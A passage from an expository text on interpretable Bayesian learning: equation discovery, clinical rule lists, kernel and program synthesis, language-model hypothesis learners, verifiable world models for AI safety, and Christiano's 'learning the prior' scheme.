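If an edit lowers the score, the program normally accepts it. If an edit raises the score by 3, the program accepts it with probability e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and otherwise keeps the current equation. (For the second and third kinds of edit, it also corrects for some edits being easier to make than to undo.) Over a long run, it visits each equation about in proportion to its posterior probability, so the equations it has visited are a sample from the posterior. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program also runs parallel copies that give less weight to the data, which helps it move on from equations that score better than their neighbours but are not the best overall. It treats x + a and a + x as the same hypothesis.

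Guimerà and colleagues first tested their equation-finding program on 400 noisy points from an invented equation, x₁(a + x₂)cos(x₁)/(b log b). The program found the right form, and 100 points would have been enough. Three other equation-finding programs failed to find it with all 400.

They then used measurements of friction in rough pipes that Johann Nikuradse made in the early 1930s. Friction depends on the pipe's roughness and on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its stickiness. The machine scientist sampled more than 18,000 equations. Many fitted very well, and none was much more probable than the rest. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this is usual with real data.

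Each sampled equation is readable, but the posterior average of thousands of them isn't, as Guimerà and colleagues acknowledge. As a compromise, they take the median of the sampled equations' predictions and pick the single equation that comes closest to it. On held-out measurements, this equation predicted friction more accurately than those of the rival programs. It also correctly predicted that friction levels off at Reynolds numbers far above any in the data, which many of the sampled equations failed to do.

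The most readable result came from adding a human idea. In 1933 the physicist Ludwig Prandtl proposed that a certain combination of friction and roughness depends on just one quantity, the roughness Reynolds number k. For that combination, the machine scientist's most probable equation was:

1.73 + 0.64 × 0.96^k − 2.62 × 0.64^k

A reader can see that both powers shrink towards zero as k grows, so the value approaches 1.73. The program found the formula, but Prandtl supplied the variable that made such a short formula possible. *A Bayesian machine scientist to compare data collapses for the Nikuradse dataset* (Reichardt, Pallarès and colleagues, 2020) compared Nikuradse and Prandtl's original way of combining the variables with several later proposals and found that the original performed best.

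### Rules for a doctor

Many people who need to check a prediction don't work with equations. In medicine, a list of if-then rules may be easier to use. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, used records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within a year. Their hypotheses, called Bayesian rule lists, are ordered lists like this one:

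| First rule that applies | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Anyone else | 8.7% |

The prior favours short lists made of short rules. Letham and colleagues set the expected length to about three rules, with about one condition each, so that the result would be roughly as complex as CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already work out by hand. The data supported somewhat longer lists, and the chosen list had seven lines in each of five runs on different parts of the data. The lists' average AUC, the chance that a list ranks a patient who had a stroke above one who did not, was 0.756, compared with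 0.721 for CHADS₂. Each line gives a range for the risk of stroke, such as 53.8 to 63.8 per cent for the first.

A rule list is easy to follow from top to bottom, but a single rule is easy to misread on its own because it applies only to cases that the earlier rules did not cover. The sixth line, for example, gives a 4.6 per cent risk for patients aged 70 or under whom the first five lines did not cover. A 65-year-old with a cerebrovascular disorder belongs on the second line, at 47.8 per cent.

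Averaging lists raises the same difficulty as averaging equations. When Letham and colleagues predicted with all their sampled lists together, the AUC rose to 0.775, but they judged the result "no longer interpretable". They suggest predicting with the whole posterior and showing the user several probable lists as examples. Each list shown would have contributed to the prediction, but none would have produced it alone.

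### Programs that draw

A rule list can link two things without describing how either came about. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, uses hypotheses that describe how the data were made. The data are handwritten characters from many alphabets, and each hypothesis is a small program for drawing one character. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each one from simpler pen movements, and sets where each new stroke joins the earlier ones. Running it again with small variations produces the same character in slightly different handwriting.

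Bayesian program learning infers which drawing programs probably produced a single image of a character. In a test of picking the matching character out of 20, its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. Because each hypothesis is a procedure, a person can check it by following the strokes with a pen, and can change one stroke to see the result. Researchers in probabilistic programming cite this kind of structure as evidence that learned programs can stay readable. However, the basic pen movements have no names, because the learner found them by grouping similar movements in people's drawings.

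### Putting questions to the whole posterior

For both equations and rule lists, averaging produced a predictor that nobody could read as a single hypothesis. Work on time series shows how a reader can still ask a narrower question, such as whether sales are rising, and get an answer that uses every hypothesis.

The language in this case describes curves. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel is a formula for how closely the curve's values at two moments are related. One simple kernel produces straight-line trends, another repeating cycles, another smooth wandering, and another pure noise. People can add or multiply these kernels, or switch from one to another at a change point. An English phrase such as "a trend plus a yearly cycle" therefore describes a sum of two kernels.

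*Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presents the Automatic Statistician, which takes advantage of this. It builds a kernel step by step, keeping the best candidate at each stage, and then turns each part of the kernel into a sentence. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (Kim and Teh, 2017) describes the output as a report of 10 to 15 pages. The original version's running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice the data takes eight times as long.

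The report describes only the winning kernel. Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, sample many kernels from the posterior instead, using random edits much like the machine scientist's. The probability that the data have a trend is then the total posterior weight of the programs that contain a trend term. With n sampled programs, each counting equally, the estimate is simply the share that contain one:

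Pr(trend | data) ≈ (number of sampled programs with a trend term) / n

Saad and colleagues did this with 60 programs for the number of airline passengers from 1948 to 1960. The grammar that generates the programs also gives each feature a prior probability, which readers can calculate from the grammar's published settings.

| Feature | Random programs from the prior | Programs sampled after seeing the data |
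|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 29% | 95% |
| Repeating cycle | 29% | 95% |
| Change point | 6% | 22% |

The first two rows are easy to interpret, since passenger numbers rose steadily and peaked every summer. In the change-point row, the probability of a sudden change more than tripled to 22 per cent, but this may reflect little more than the length of the programs. A program needs at least one operator to combine a trend with a cycle, and the prior makes one operator in ten a change point, so a random program with two operators contains a change point 19 per cent of the time, whatever the data. With only 60 programs, the 22 per cent is also uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

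The count can also miss a feature because it looks for a symbol in the program's text. Over twelve years, a smooth-wandering kernel that varies very slowly can look just like a trend, but a search for trend terms would miss it. Even so, when Saad and colleagues tried the counts on five real series and a flat line, treating a feature as present if more than half the programs had it, the answers always matched the structure of the series.

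In the drug example, a doctor could likewise ask for the total weight of the hypotheses in which the drug damages the liver. But each hypothesis would have to mention the liver in a form that a program could search for.

### World models that people can audit

Some researchers want to extend this approach from curves and diagnoses to models used to decide what an AI system may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Tenenbaum, proposes a system with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of possible actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier tries to prove that the AI system's actions will meet the specification, or at least to bound the probability that they won't.

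Any such proof applies only to the world model. If a model of an electricity grid leaves out the fact that power lines sag in hot weather, the proof covers a grid whose lines never sag. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models partly by how well people can check them. They place a neural network that nobody has examined near the bottom, and they rank a model of explicit causes and probabilities much higher if experts have fully audited it, even if a machine helped write it.

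ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this. Its plan includes languages in which experts and AI systems can write world models together, and a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within limits that a verifier has confirmed.

By 2026 AI systems could write candidate models quickly, which makes checking them more important. For example, in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) have coding agents write new kernels as programs. An arbitrary program may not be a valid kernel, because it may imply that some quantity has a negative variance. Testing a kernel on examples does not reliably detect this. In their stress tests, 22 to 58 per cent of the generated kernels that passed a first round of numerical checks failed at other scales or dimensions. They therefore let the agent write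 only a component, and a trusted program assembles the kernel by rules that guarantee validity.

This separates an untrusted author from a trusted checker, much as the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal does. However, the checker guarantees only that the kernel makes mathematical sense. Data are still needed to judge whether the kernel describes the world correctly, and a safety proof would need assurance about that as well.

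### What the language leaves out

A learner can never come to believe a hypothesis that its language cannot express, because that hypothesis has a prior of zero and therefore a posterior of zero, whatever the data. In Letham and colleagues' stroke study, no rule could combine more than two conditions or include a "not". If a drug were dangerous only to women over 70 with diabetes, no single rule could express this, because it involves three conditions. A preliminary search had also removed conditions that appeared too rarely.

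The posterior does not reveal this, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the truth is a curve, but the learner in the earlier comparison can consider only constants and lines. If the line's squared error is half the constant's, the learner favors the line by about 10^146 to 1 after 1,000 measurements, so it is practically certain of a false equation. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues would not apply here, because it requires the true hypothesis to be in the space.

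A learner whose language cannot express the true equation may still predict well within the range of its data. Guimerà and colleagues gave the machine scientist data from Bessel functions, which describe things like the vibration of a drum and which its operations cannot express exactly. It found equations about as accurate as long polynomial approximations. Outside the range of the data, however, an approximation can go badly wrong. For instance, a polynomial eventually grows without limit, whereas a Bessel function keeps oscillating. People may notice such failures by comparing predictions with new data. Duvenaud and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, say that one advantage of their kernels is that people can check the separate components.

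Suwandi and colleagues measured how much a fixed language worsens an agent's results. They ran the same agent with the same budget under two conditions, either free to write new kernels or restricted to combining standard ones. The unrestricted search did better in 11 of 12 paired runs, and its prediction error on new kinds of problem was about 8 per cent lower. The problems were artificial test functions, so the difference could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

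The results remained readable in the wider language. One of the discovered kernels gently stretches each coordinate and then folds it, so that points on opposite sides of the fold get similar values. A person who understood the program revised it and reduced its error by a further 5.7 per cent. But Suwandi and colleagues' search selects the kernel that does best on a set of validation problems, rather than sampling kernels in proportion to their posterior probability. It therefore doesn't give the probability of a fold in the way that Saad and colleagues' method gives the probability of a trend.

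## Writing hypotheses in ordinary language and weighing them with a language model

Suwandi and colleagues widened their language by letting an agent write new kernels, but every hypothesis was still a kernel. Ordinary language can express far more, including rules about numbers, shapes or patients, and people can read it without learning a notation. Two obstacles used to prevent its use as a hypothesis space. Nobody could search through all possible sentences for the ones that fit some data, and a sentence like "mostly round numbers" gives no probabilities until somebody interprets it.

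Language models can help a learner find and test hypotheses written in ordinary language. Given some data, a model can write a few dozen plausible explanations, so the learner doesn't have to search every possible sentence. Another call to a model applies each explanation to particular cases, either directly or by turning it into code. An ordinary program then compares the answers with the data and gives more weight to the explanations that fit.

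### Proposing in English and checking in Python

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built an early learner of this kind, which several later ones follow, and tried it on Tenenbaum's number game. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, reads examples such as 16, 8, 2 and 64 and completes a description of the hidden concept. It does this up to 100 times. Codex then translates each description into Python, and running the code on the numbers from 1 to 100 shows which ones belong. The likelihood is Tenenbaum's size principle with an allowance for noise:

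p(x | C) = (1 − ε) · [x in C] / |C| + ε / 100

Here [x in C] is 1 if the number x belongs to the concept C and 0 otherwise, |C| is the number of members of C, and ε is the small probability that an example comes from anywhere between 1 and 100. Because of the last term, a single example outside C makes C much less probable but doesn't rule it out.

The learner weights each proposed concept by its likelihood times its prior, then averages over the proposals. Codex suggests some concepts more often than others, and a strict method would correct for this by dividing each weight by the probability of the proposal. Users could not get that probability from the most capable models at the time, so Ellis removes duplicates instead. If the model writes "powers of two" 60 times out of 100, the phrase counts once, which is roughly what the division would achieve.

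Ellis compared two priors. One is the probability that a small language model gives to a description's text. The other is learned from people's ratings. A program turns each description into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, and training adjusts a weight for each number until the learner's averaged predictions match the ratings. Training needs only these ratings, so nobody has to describe the concept they had in mind.

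With the tuned prior and 50 to 100 proposals, the learner very closely matched unseen ratings. Tenenbaum's model, by comparison, has 5,083 hypotheses. The match was much worse when the hypotheses were in Python rather than English, even with a tuned prior, and it was also poor when Codex proposed hypotheses without being given the examples.

A harder test used records of 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, with feedback after each small batch. With 100 proposed hypotheses per batch, the learner accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers and came within 3 per cent of their accuracy. A competing model that searched a fixed logical language of 28 basic terms fitted people's answers slightly less well after about a billion search moves.

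Ellis then added two concepts, shapes of the most common colour and shapes of the least common colour. Sixteen new participants learned them quickly. The learner and the participants both needed two batches for the most common colour, while for the least common the learner needed four and the participants three. The learner could express both concepts in English without anyone having planned for them, but the rival could not learn either because its 28 terms cannot express them.

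The descriptions also suggest why people make mistakes. For one concept, the correct object had to be blue and the largest of all the objects. People instead answered as if the rule were "the largest blue object", which was also the learner's most probable description.

However, the learner tests the Python translation rather than the English description. If the description is "numbers around 20", the translation has to use an exact range, and someone reading only the English can't tell whether 26 is in it. Ellis acknowledges that natural language is usually ambiguous and leaves open whether a learner could do without the precise version.

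### Rewriting one hypothesis until it fits

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, do without the code. They give a language model a written rule and an input, and it returns a prediction. In a separate call, they give a language model the rule, ten inputs, the predictions and the right answers, and it rewrites the rule. On data from y = 3x² + x + 2 plus noise, Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, first wrote a rule for a straight line. It then noted that the line fitted badly, changed the rule to a quadratic, and adjusted the numbers in the remaining steps.

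A user can add knowledge by typing it in. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o learn to recognise pneumonia from 100 chest X-rays. When they told it what the images were for, its final rule included medical signs such as "pneumatocele formation". It also did better on new images than when it had to describe generic features such as "uniform texture".

The rewriting can also go wrong. In one run on the quadratic data, the rule stayed a straight line to the end. In a task with two separate clusters of points, the first rewrite divided them perfectly at x = 0, but the model kept revising the rule until it became a very deep decision tree. The method does not favour short rules over long ones. The model also makes arithmetic mistakes when it applies a correct equation, so its predictions can differ from what the written rule implies, and it is unclear how much they depend on the rule.

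### Ten hypotheses at a time

Verbalized machine learning keeps every rewrite, so one bad revision can erase a good rule for good. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep ten rules at once and treat them as an approximate sample from a posterior. To start, they ask Llama-3-70B ten times for a rule that fits the same few examples, with a different degree of randomness each time. In the simpler of their two versions, each rule then goes through 20 rounds of the following steps:

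1. The language model applies the rule to ten training examples.
2. It sees the rule's predictions beside the right answers and writes a revised rule.
3. It applies the revised rule to the same ten examples.
4. If the revised rule has at least as high a likelihood, it replaces the old one. If not, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.

The likelihood depends only on the predictions. In tasks with yes-or-no answers, each right answer multiplies a rule's likelihood by 0.95 and each wrong one by 0.05, so every additional mistake divides the likelihood by 19. A revision that makes one more mistake than the old rule is kept about 5 per cent of the time, and one that makes two more, about 0.3 per cent. For numerical predictions, each example contributes a factor of e^(−error²/2). The final prediction weights all ten rules equally.

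Equal votes give a poor rule as much influence as a good one. The other version therefore weights each rule by its likelihood L on the last 40 examples:

w ∝ L^(1/β)

The number β falls from 10 to 1 during training. At the start, an extra mistake divides a rule's weight by only 1.3, which gives weak rules time to improve. By the end, it divides the weight by 19. The program also tracks 1/Σw², which is 10 when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single rule has nearly all the weight. If this value drops below 5, the program resamples, copying the strong rules and discarding the weak ones. The language model then rewrites all ten rules, making small changes to the better half and freer changes to the rest.

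This version has no accept-or-reject step, so a bad rewrite stays until it loses weight in the next round. In the published procedure, the last rewrite comes after the last weighing, so the final predictions use the rewritten rules with weights calculated for the rules they replaced.

### Results on seven small tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on seven artificial tasks with 100 training examples each, running each test three times. Two tasks involve hidden rules about sequences of four whole numbers. The rest involve classifying points on a plane or fitting curves.

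| Task | One run of verbalized machine learning | Five runs, combined equally | Ten rules, accept or reject | Ten rules, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the digit sum even? (accuracy) | 87.2% | 67.2% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Is there a zero? (accuracy) | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two circles (accuracy) | 97.5% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Two clusters (accuracy) | 80.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
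| Straight line (squared error) | 8.68 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Quadratic (squared error) | 74.77 | 28.31 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Sine wave (squared error) | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

On the digit-sum task, combining the votes of five runs surprisingly did worse than using a single run. The single-run figure of 87.2 per cent is an average of only three runs, which scored 96.7, 100 and 65 per cent. The 15 separate runs behind the combined votes averaged about 60 per cent, and only four of them got everything right, so the single-run figure was partly luck. When most runs have a wrong rule, they outvote the right one. Reweighting solves this because a rule that is right half the time makes about 20 mistakes in 40 examples and is left with practically no weight.

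This is good evidence for weighting rules by their fit, but weaker evidence for the rest of the procedure. The reweighted version took 15.8 times as long as a single run, while five runs took 4.7 times as long. In all three repetitions of the digit-sum task, at least one of the five runs scored 100 per cent, so keeping the run that best fitted the training examples would probably have found the right rule in about a third of the time. The reweighted version's advantage is somewhat clearer on the quadratic, where even the run with the best test score had an average error of 4.44.

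Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of the simpler version to its accept-or-reject step. When they removed this step, accuracy on the digit-sum task fell from 97.2 to 75.0 per cent. But the intact method, also with ten rules, scored 90.6 per cent in the main experiment and 75.6 per cent in another. Its scores therefore vary by about as much as this drop, and three repetitions are too few to tell whether the drop came from removing the step or from chance.

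The appendix prints some of the rules. For the digit-sum task, the top rule gives the label as "1 if the sum of the integers in the sequence is even", and the ten final rules express that idea in four different wordings. For the circles, one rule puts the boundary at a radius of about 0.615, and the others put it at radii from 0.45 to 0.69. A single run that scored 36.7 per cent on the zero task ended with the rule that the sequence must contain exactly two identical numbers that are not adjacent. Anyone could reject this rule after reading it and looking at a few examples.

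These rules are all easy to read, but their weights can mislead. The top digit-sum rule has a weight of only 0.111, which looks like doubt until a reader notices that the other rules agree with it. Zhang and colleagues say that readers can inspect the posterior, but they did not test this with readers. The claim is still plausible for rules of one or two sentences.

### Why the weights only approximate a posterior

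The accept-or-reject step comes from a standard technique, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which the machine scientist also uses for its equations. In the exact version, a learner that holds hypothesis h accepts a proposed replacement h′ with probability

α = min(1, [p(D | h′) p(h′) / p(D | h) p(h)] × [q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h)])

where D is the data and q(h′ | h) is the probability of proposing h′ when the current hypothesis is h. Zhang and colleagues keep only the likelihoods. The other terms require the probability that a language model would write a particular hypothesis, and their method uses nothing from the model except the text it returns. They say openly that the result is close to the posterior at best.

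Dropping the prior removes the penalty on contrived rules. The only safeguard against rules like "powers of two except 32" is that a language model may seldom write them. That tendency acts as a prior of unknown strength.

Dropping the proposal term favours the rules that the model writes most often. Suppose two rules fit equally well and deserve equal probability, but the model rewrites A as B nine times in ten and B as A only one time in ten. With the shortened formula, the learner accepts every change, so it spends 90 per cent of its time on B. With the full formula, it would accept a change from A to B only one time in nine and divide its time equally. The shortened formula also scores each revision on the same ten examples the model used to write it, so a revision that only fixes those ten mistakes looks better than it is.

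These errors may not matter for many predictions, but they do matter for the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, which depends on the prior of the true hypothesis. A sentence can appear among the ten and still have a prior that nobody can compute. Other designs do assign a numerical prior. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) scores each proposed program by the probability a code model assigns to its text.

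### Searching for a few good questions

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the language model a narrower job. Their hypothesis is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?", with a numerical weight for each. The language model answers the questions for every record, and a standard formula combines the answers:

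p(outcome) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁·answer₁ + … + θ_K·answer_K)

Each answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the θs are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A reader can see which questions the model uses, the answer to each for a given patient, and how much each answer counted.

The program replaces one question at a time. It drops a question and lists the words and phrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss. The language model uses this list to suggest replacements and answers them for every record, and the program decides whether to accept one. Feng and colleagues had to choose how much data to show the model before it makes suggestions. If it is shown none, most suggestions are irrelevant and the search is slow. If it is shown everything, the program treats its suggestions as draws from the posterior and accepts them all, so it can no longer use the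 data to correct the model's mistakes.

Feng and colleagues show the language model a random half of the data and use the other half to judge its suggestions. The probability of accepting a new list of questions is the ratio of the new and old lists' likelihoods on the half the model has not seen. This ratio also omits the prior and proposal terms, but the omission is better justified here, because those terms cancel exactly if the model's suggestions match what some prior would imply after the first half of the data. Language models meet this condition only roughly. But Feng and colleagues prove that as the data grow without limit, the search settles on the best-predicting sets of questions even if the model's suggestions follow no consistent prior. With a thousand patients, the exact probabilities may still be off.

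In one experiment, the method learned to distinguish the species within each of 37 groups of birds without telling the language model that the labels were species. Its average accuracy was 0.680, compared with 0.664 for an image-recognition network and 0.658 for a similar model that used 312 features chosen and recorded by people. The margins of error are about 0.05 to 0.07, so the safe conclusion is that the readable model lost no accuracy on these small datasets.

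A hospital also wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would soon be readmitted. Its existing model, which used laboratory values and similar records, had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the doctors' notes raised the AUC to 0.64 on 500 new patients, with a range of 0.58 to 0.70. As in Saad and colleagues' work, readers can count the sampled hypotheses that have a certain feature. A question about past drug use appeared in 76 per cent of them.

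Feng and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate questions for clinical relevance from 1 to 3, without telling them which method had produced each one. Questions from Feng and colleagues' method averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods, including the hospital's original model, averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians also noticed that some questions pointed to something the hospital could do, such as making sure that patients had follow-up appointments. The clinicians found the questions sensible, but nobody tested whether they could use them to predict the model's output for a patient.

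### Learning in the same order as people

The four designs so far differ in whether they rely on English or code. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses both for every hypothesis. The prior depends on the English description and the likelihood on a Python version of it. For number concepts, the prior is proportional to e^(−number of words), so each extra word divides a hypothesis's prior probability by about 2.7. "Powers of two except 32" thus starts at about a seventh of the probability of "powers of two". Murphy had to supply that judgement by hand, whereas here it comes from counting words. The count is crude, because it also makes "evens" about 2.7 times as probable as "even numbers", although the two mean the same thing.

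Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the learner with records of human performance to test whether people learn in this way. In one set of 250 tasks, people see examples of a list of numbers before and after an operation and have to work out what the operation is. With five proposals from GPT-4, the learner was much better at predicting which tasks people find hard than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates. They also compared progress from one example to the next on 100 of the tasks, and the learner came closest to people's progress on 70 of them.

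The order of the examples mattered as well. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep to it. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent would reach the same posterior either way, because the order in which likelihoods are multiplied doesn't affect their product. The learner of Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduces the human pattern because it carries forward only 70 hypotheses from one example to the next. Reducing this to 20 hypotheses imitated people who were memorising other numbers at the same time.

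The learner's beliefs depend on which data happened to arrive first. This is a success for a theory of human thinking but a fault in a system whose probabilities people intend to rely on. More computation should reduce the fault, but it also makes the learner less human. In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of shapes to discover a hidden rule, the learner matched people less well once its computing budget was too large.

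Some hypotheses can't be translated into Python. In a shopping experiment, the hypotheses were products that a customer might want, and the learner asked questions to find the right one. No simple program can decide whether a given shampoo is consistent with a customer's answer, so a language model judged it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach can't learn anything the language model doesn't already understand.

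### Choosing the next example

A learner with several explicit hypotheses can look for the example that would best distinguish them. If "powers of two" and "even numbers" are both still possible, the learner should ask about 10 rather than 32, because 32 fits both hypotheses and 10 fits only one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses this method to help people who know what a program should do but can't write it. The learner shows the user an input, the user gives the right output, and the learner discards every candidate program that produces a different one.

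In Chan and Cotterell's method, a language model writes 64 candidate Python programs. They use models whose probabilities they can read, so they can calculate the prior and correct for how the model proposes programs. They also run every candidate on 64 test inputs and treat programs with identical outputs as one hypothesis. This avoids the problem with the digit-sum rules, whose weight was spread over several wordings. At each step, the learner picks the input whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and it stops when one group of programs has more than half the weight.

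They prove a limit on the number of questions. If the right group has prior probability p, and every answer is sure to provide at least γ bits of information, the learner needs at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. One bit halves the remaining possibilities. With p at one in a thousand and one bit per answer, nine questions are enough, because nine doublings take the right group from 0.001 to above one half. The learner can still stop on a wrong program, but only if that program's group had a higher prior than the right one and agrees with every answer so far.

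In tests on 1,114 Python functions with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, between 34 and 63 per cent of runs settled on a wrong program. All six models were far too confident at the start: the group of programs with the most weight was right much less often than its weight implied. A prior can therefore be computable and still be poor, and if a wrong group starts with more than half the weight, the search ends before the learner asks any questions.

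Even so, the method usually improved on a language model that chose its own questions and decided when to stop. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11.3 to 33.2 per cent of functions correct when it began with ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B, starting from one example, needed 9.0 examples on average instead of 19.5. One model, Ministral-8B, did worse, falling from 23.9 to 17.0 per cent. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and the largest of the six was the most accurate.

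Choosing the questions carefully saved about one example per run compared with choosing them at random, but made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the candidates included a correct program, and in 13 to 49 per cent of runs the model produced none that agreed with all the answers. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), whose method keeps the proposed program with the fewest errors on held-out examples, estimates how many proposals a learner needs. If each proposal has a probability p of being good, the learner needs roughly 1/p proposals, however many programs the language can express. If p is 1 per cent, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of 64 independent proposals is good, and an 8 per cent chance that none of 256 is. In Chan and Cotterell's tests, accuracy was still rising at 256 proposals.

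## Searching for hypotheses that people find plausible and can use

The learners that write hypotheses in English mostly take their prior from something convenient, such as the number of words in a hypothesis or what the language model that wrote it tends to write. Neither measures plausibility very well. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed asking people to judge how plausible a hypothesis is before seeing any data, and to predict particular cases on the assumption that it is true. Computers would then search for the hypothesis that does best on plausibility and predictive accuracy together. He hoped this would deal with his worry that a network's own prior favours answers that merely look right.

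### Dividing the work

Suppose a planner has several years of forecasting questions and their outcomes, and wants forecasts for the coming years. The usual method is to train a network on the old questions and run it on the new ones. Many networks fit the old questions, and details of the training determine which one the planner gets, which may be, for instance, the one with the smallest weights or the one that is easiest to find. Christiano points out that none of these preferences comes close to selecting what a sensible person would believe after studying the same records.

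If there are few records and few new questions, the planner could hire someone to study the records and make the forecasts. If there are many new questions, that person can answer a random sample of them, and a network trained to imitate those answers can answer the rest. The network then only handles questions of the kind it was trained on, because the person has already generalized from the past records to the new questions.

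The hard case is when there are billions of records, far more than anyone can read. Christiano's answer is to search for a text, Z, that contains what a forecaster would have learned from them. In the simplest version it is a few pages of background material, with some rules for extending trends, some assumptions and some estimated quantities. The best Z is the one with the highest score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

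Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to Z before seeing the records. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who takes Z as given would assign to the recorded outcome y of question x, and the sum runs over all the records. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is the usual prior times likelihood, except that both come from human judgement. Nobody has to consider more than one record at a time. People can't go through billions of records for every candidate Z, so networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and the search uses the networks' outputs.

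### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Some hired labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no breed guide exists. They have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. They need to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. Here Z is a set of written instructions for labelling, and two of the candidates differ in what they have under "husky":

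- a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf
- any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half

Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, and a network trained in the usual way may well learn the one about snow. But the labellers know that a breed's name normally refers to the dog, not the ground. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and people using either guide give the right label a probability of 0.95 each time. Suppose they also give the first guide a prior of one in a hundred and the second a prior of one in a million.

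| | Wolf-like dog | White in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Log-probability of the 1,000 labels | −51.3 | −51.3 |
| Score | −55.9 | −65.1 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first guide's log-probability is higher by 9.2, which makes it 10,000 times as probable. This difference comes entirely from the prior, which decides the result only because the two guides fit almost equally well. Snow is easy to spot, so people using the second guide might be a little more confident. If they gave the right labels a probability of 0.96, the second guide would gain 10.5 and overtake the first. With 100,000 photographs, an average advantage of 0.0001 in log-probability per photograph would be enough to outweigh the prior.

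A plausible guide therefore has to fit almost as well as any implausible one. Here, a guide could do this by describing the dog and adding that all the huskies in the first set were photographed in winter. The labellers could then use the snow where it helps and would know not to expect it elsewhere.

In Barnes's version, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. People compare pairs of guides for plausibility and label photographs with a given guide in hand. Networks learn to imitate both judgements.
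2. A search looks for the guide with the highest score. As it reaches new guides, people judge those too, and the networks train on the new judgements. Otherwise the search could end up at a guide that scores well only because the imitation of human judgement is wrong about it.
3. People use the winning guide to label a random sample of the second set.
4. Another network learns to imitate these labels and labels the rest.

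Z can describe several possible rules instead of one. Christiano wants it to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far Z's probabilities differ from the prior's, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each observation's score is the average log-probability that Z's hypotheses give it, the best possible Z is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

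For example, in the number game, suppose "powers of two" and "even numbers" are equally probable at the start, and 16 is the only example. A Z that assigns all the probability to "powers of two" scores −2.48. A Z that assigns the two hypotheses their posterior probabilities, 89 per cent and 11 per cent, scores −2.37, the highest possible score. However, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, says that whenever anyone describes the scheme concretely, it seems to amount to finding the single most probable Z.

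### Rare failures

The network in the last step labels photographs from the same pool as its training sample, so it faces no distribution shift, but it could still give rare disastrous answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of Christiano's post, asked what would happen if people supplied N answers and the network then had to give ten times as many. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer at random once in every 10N cases. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without one, and then a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use.

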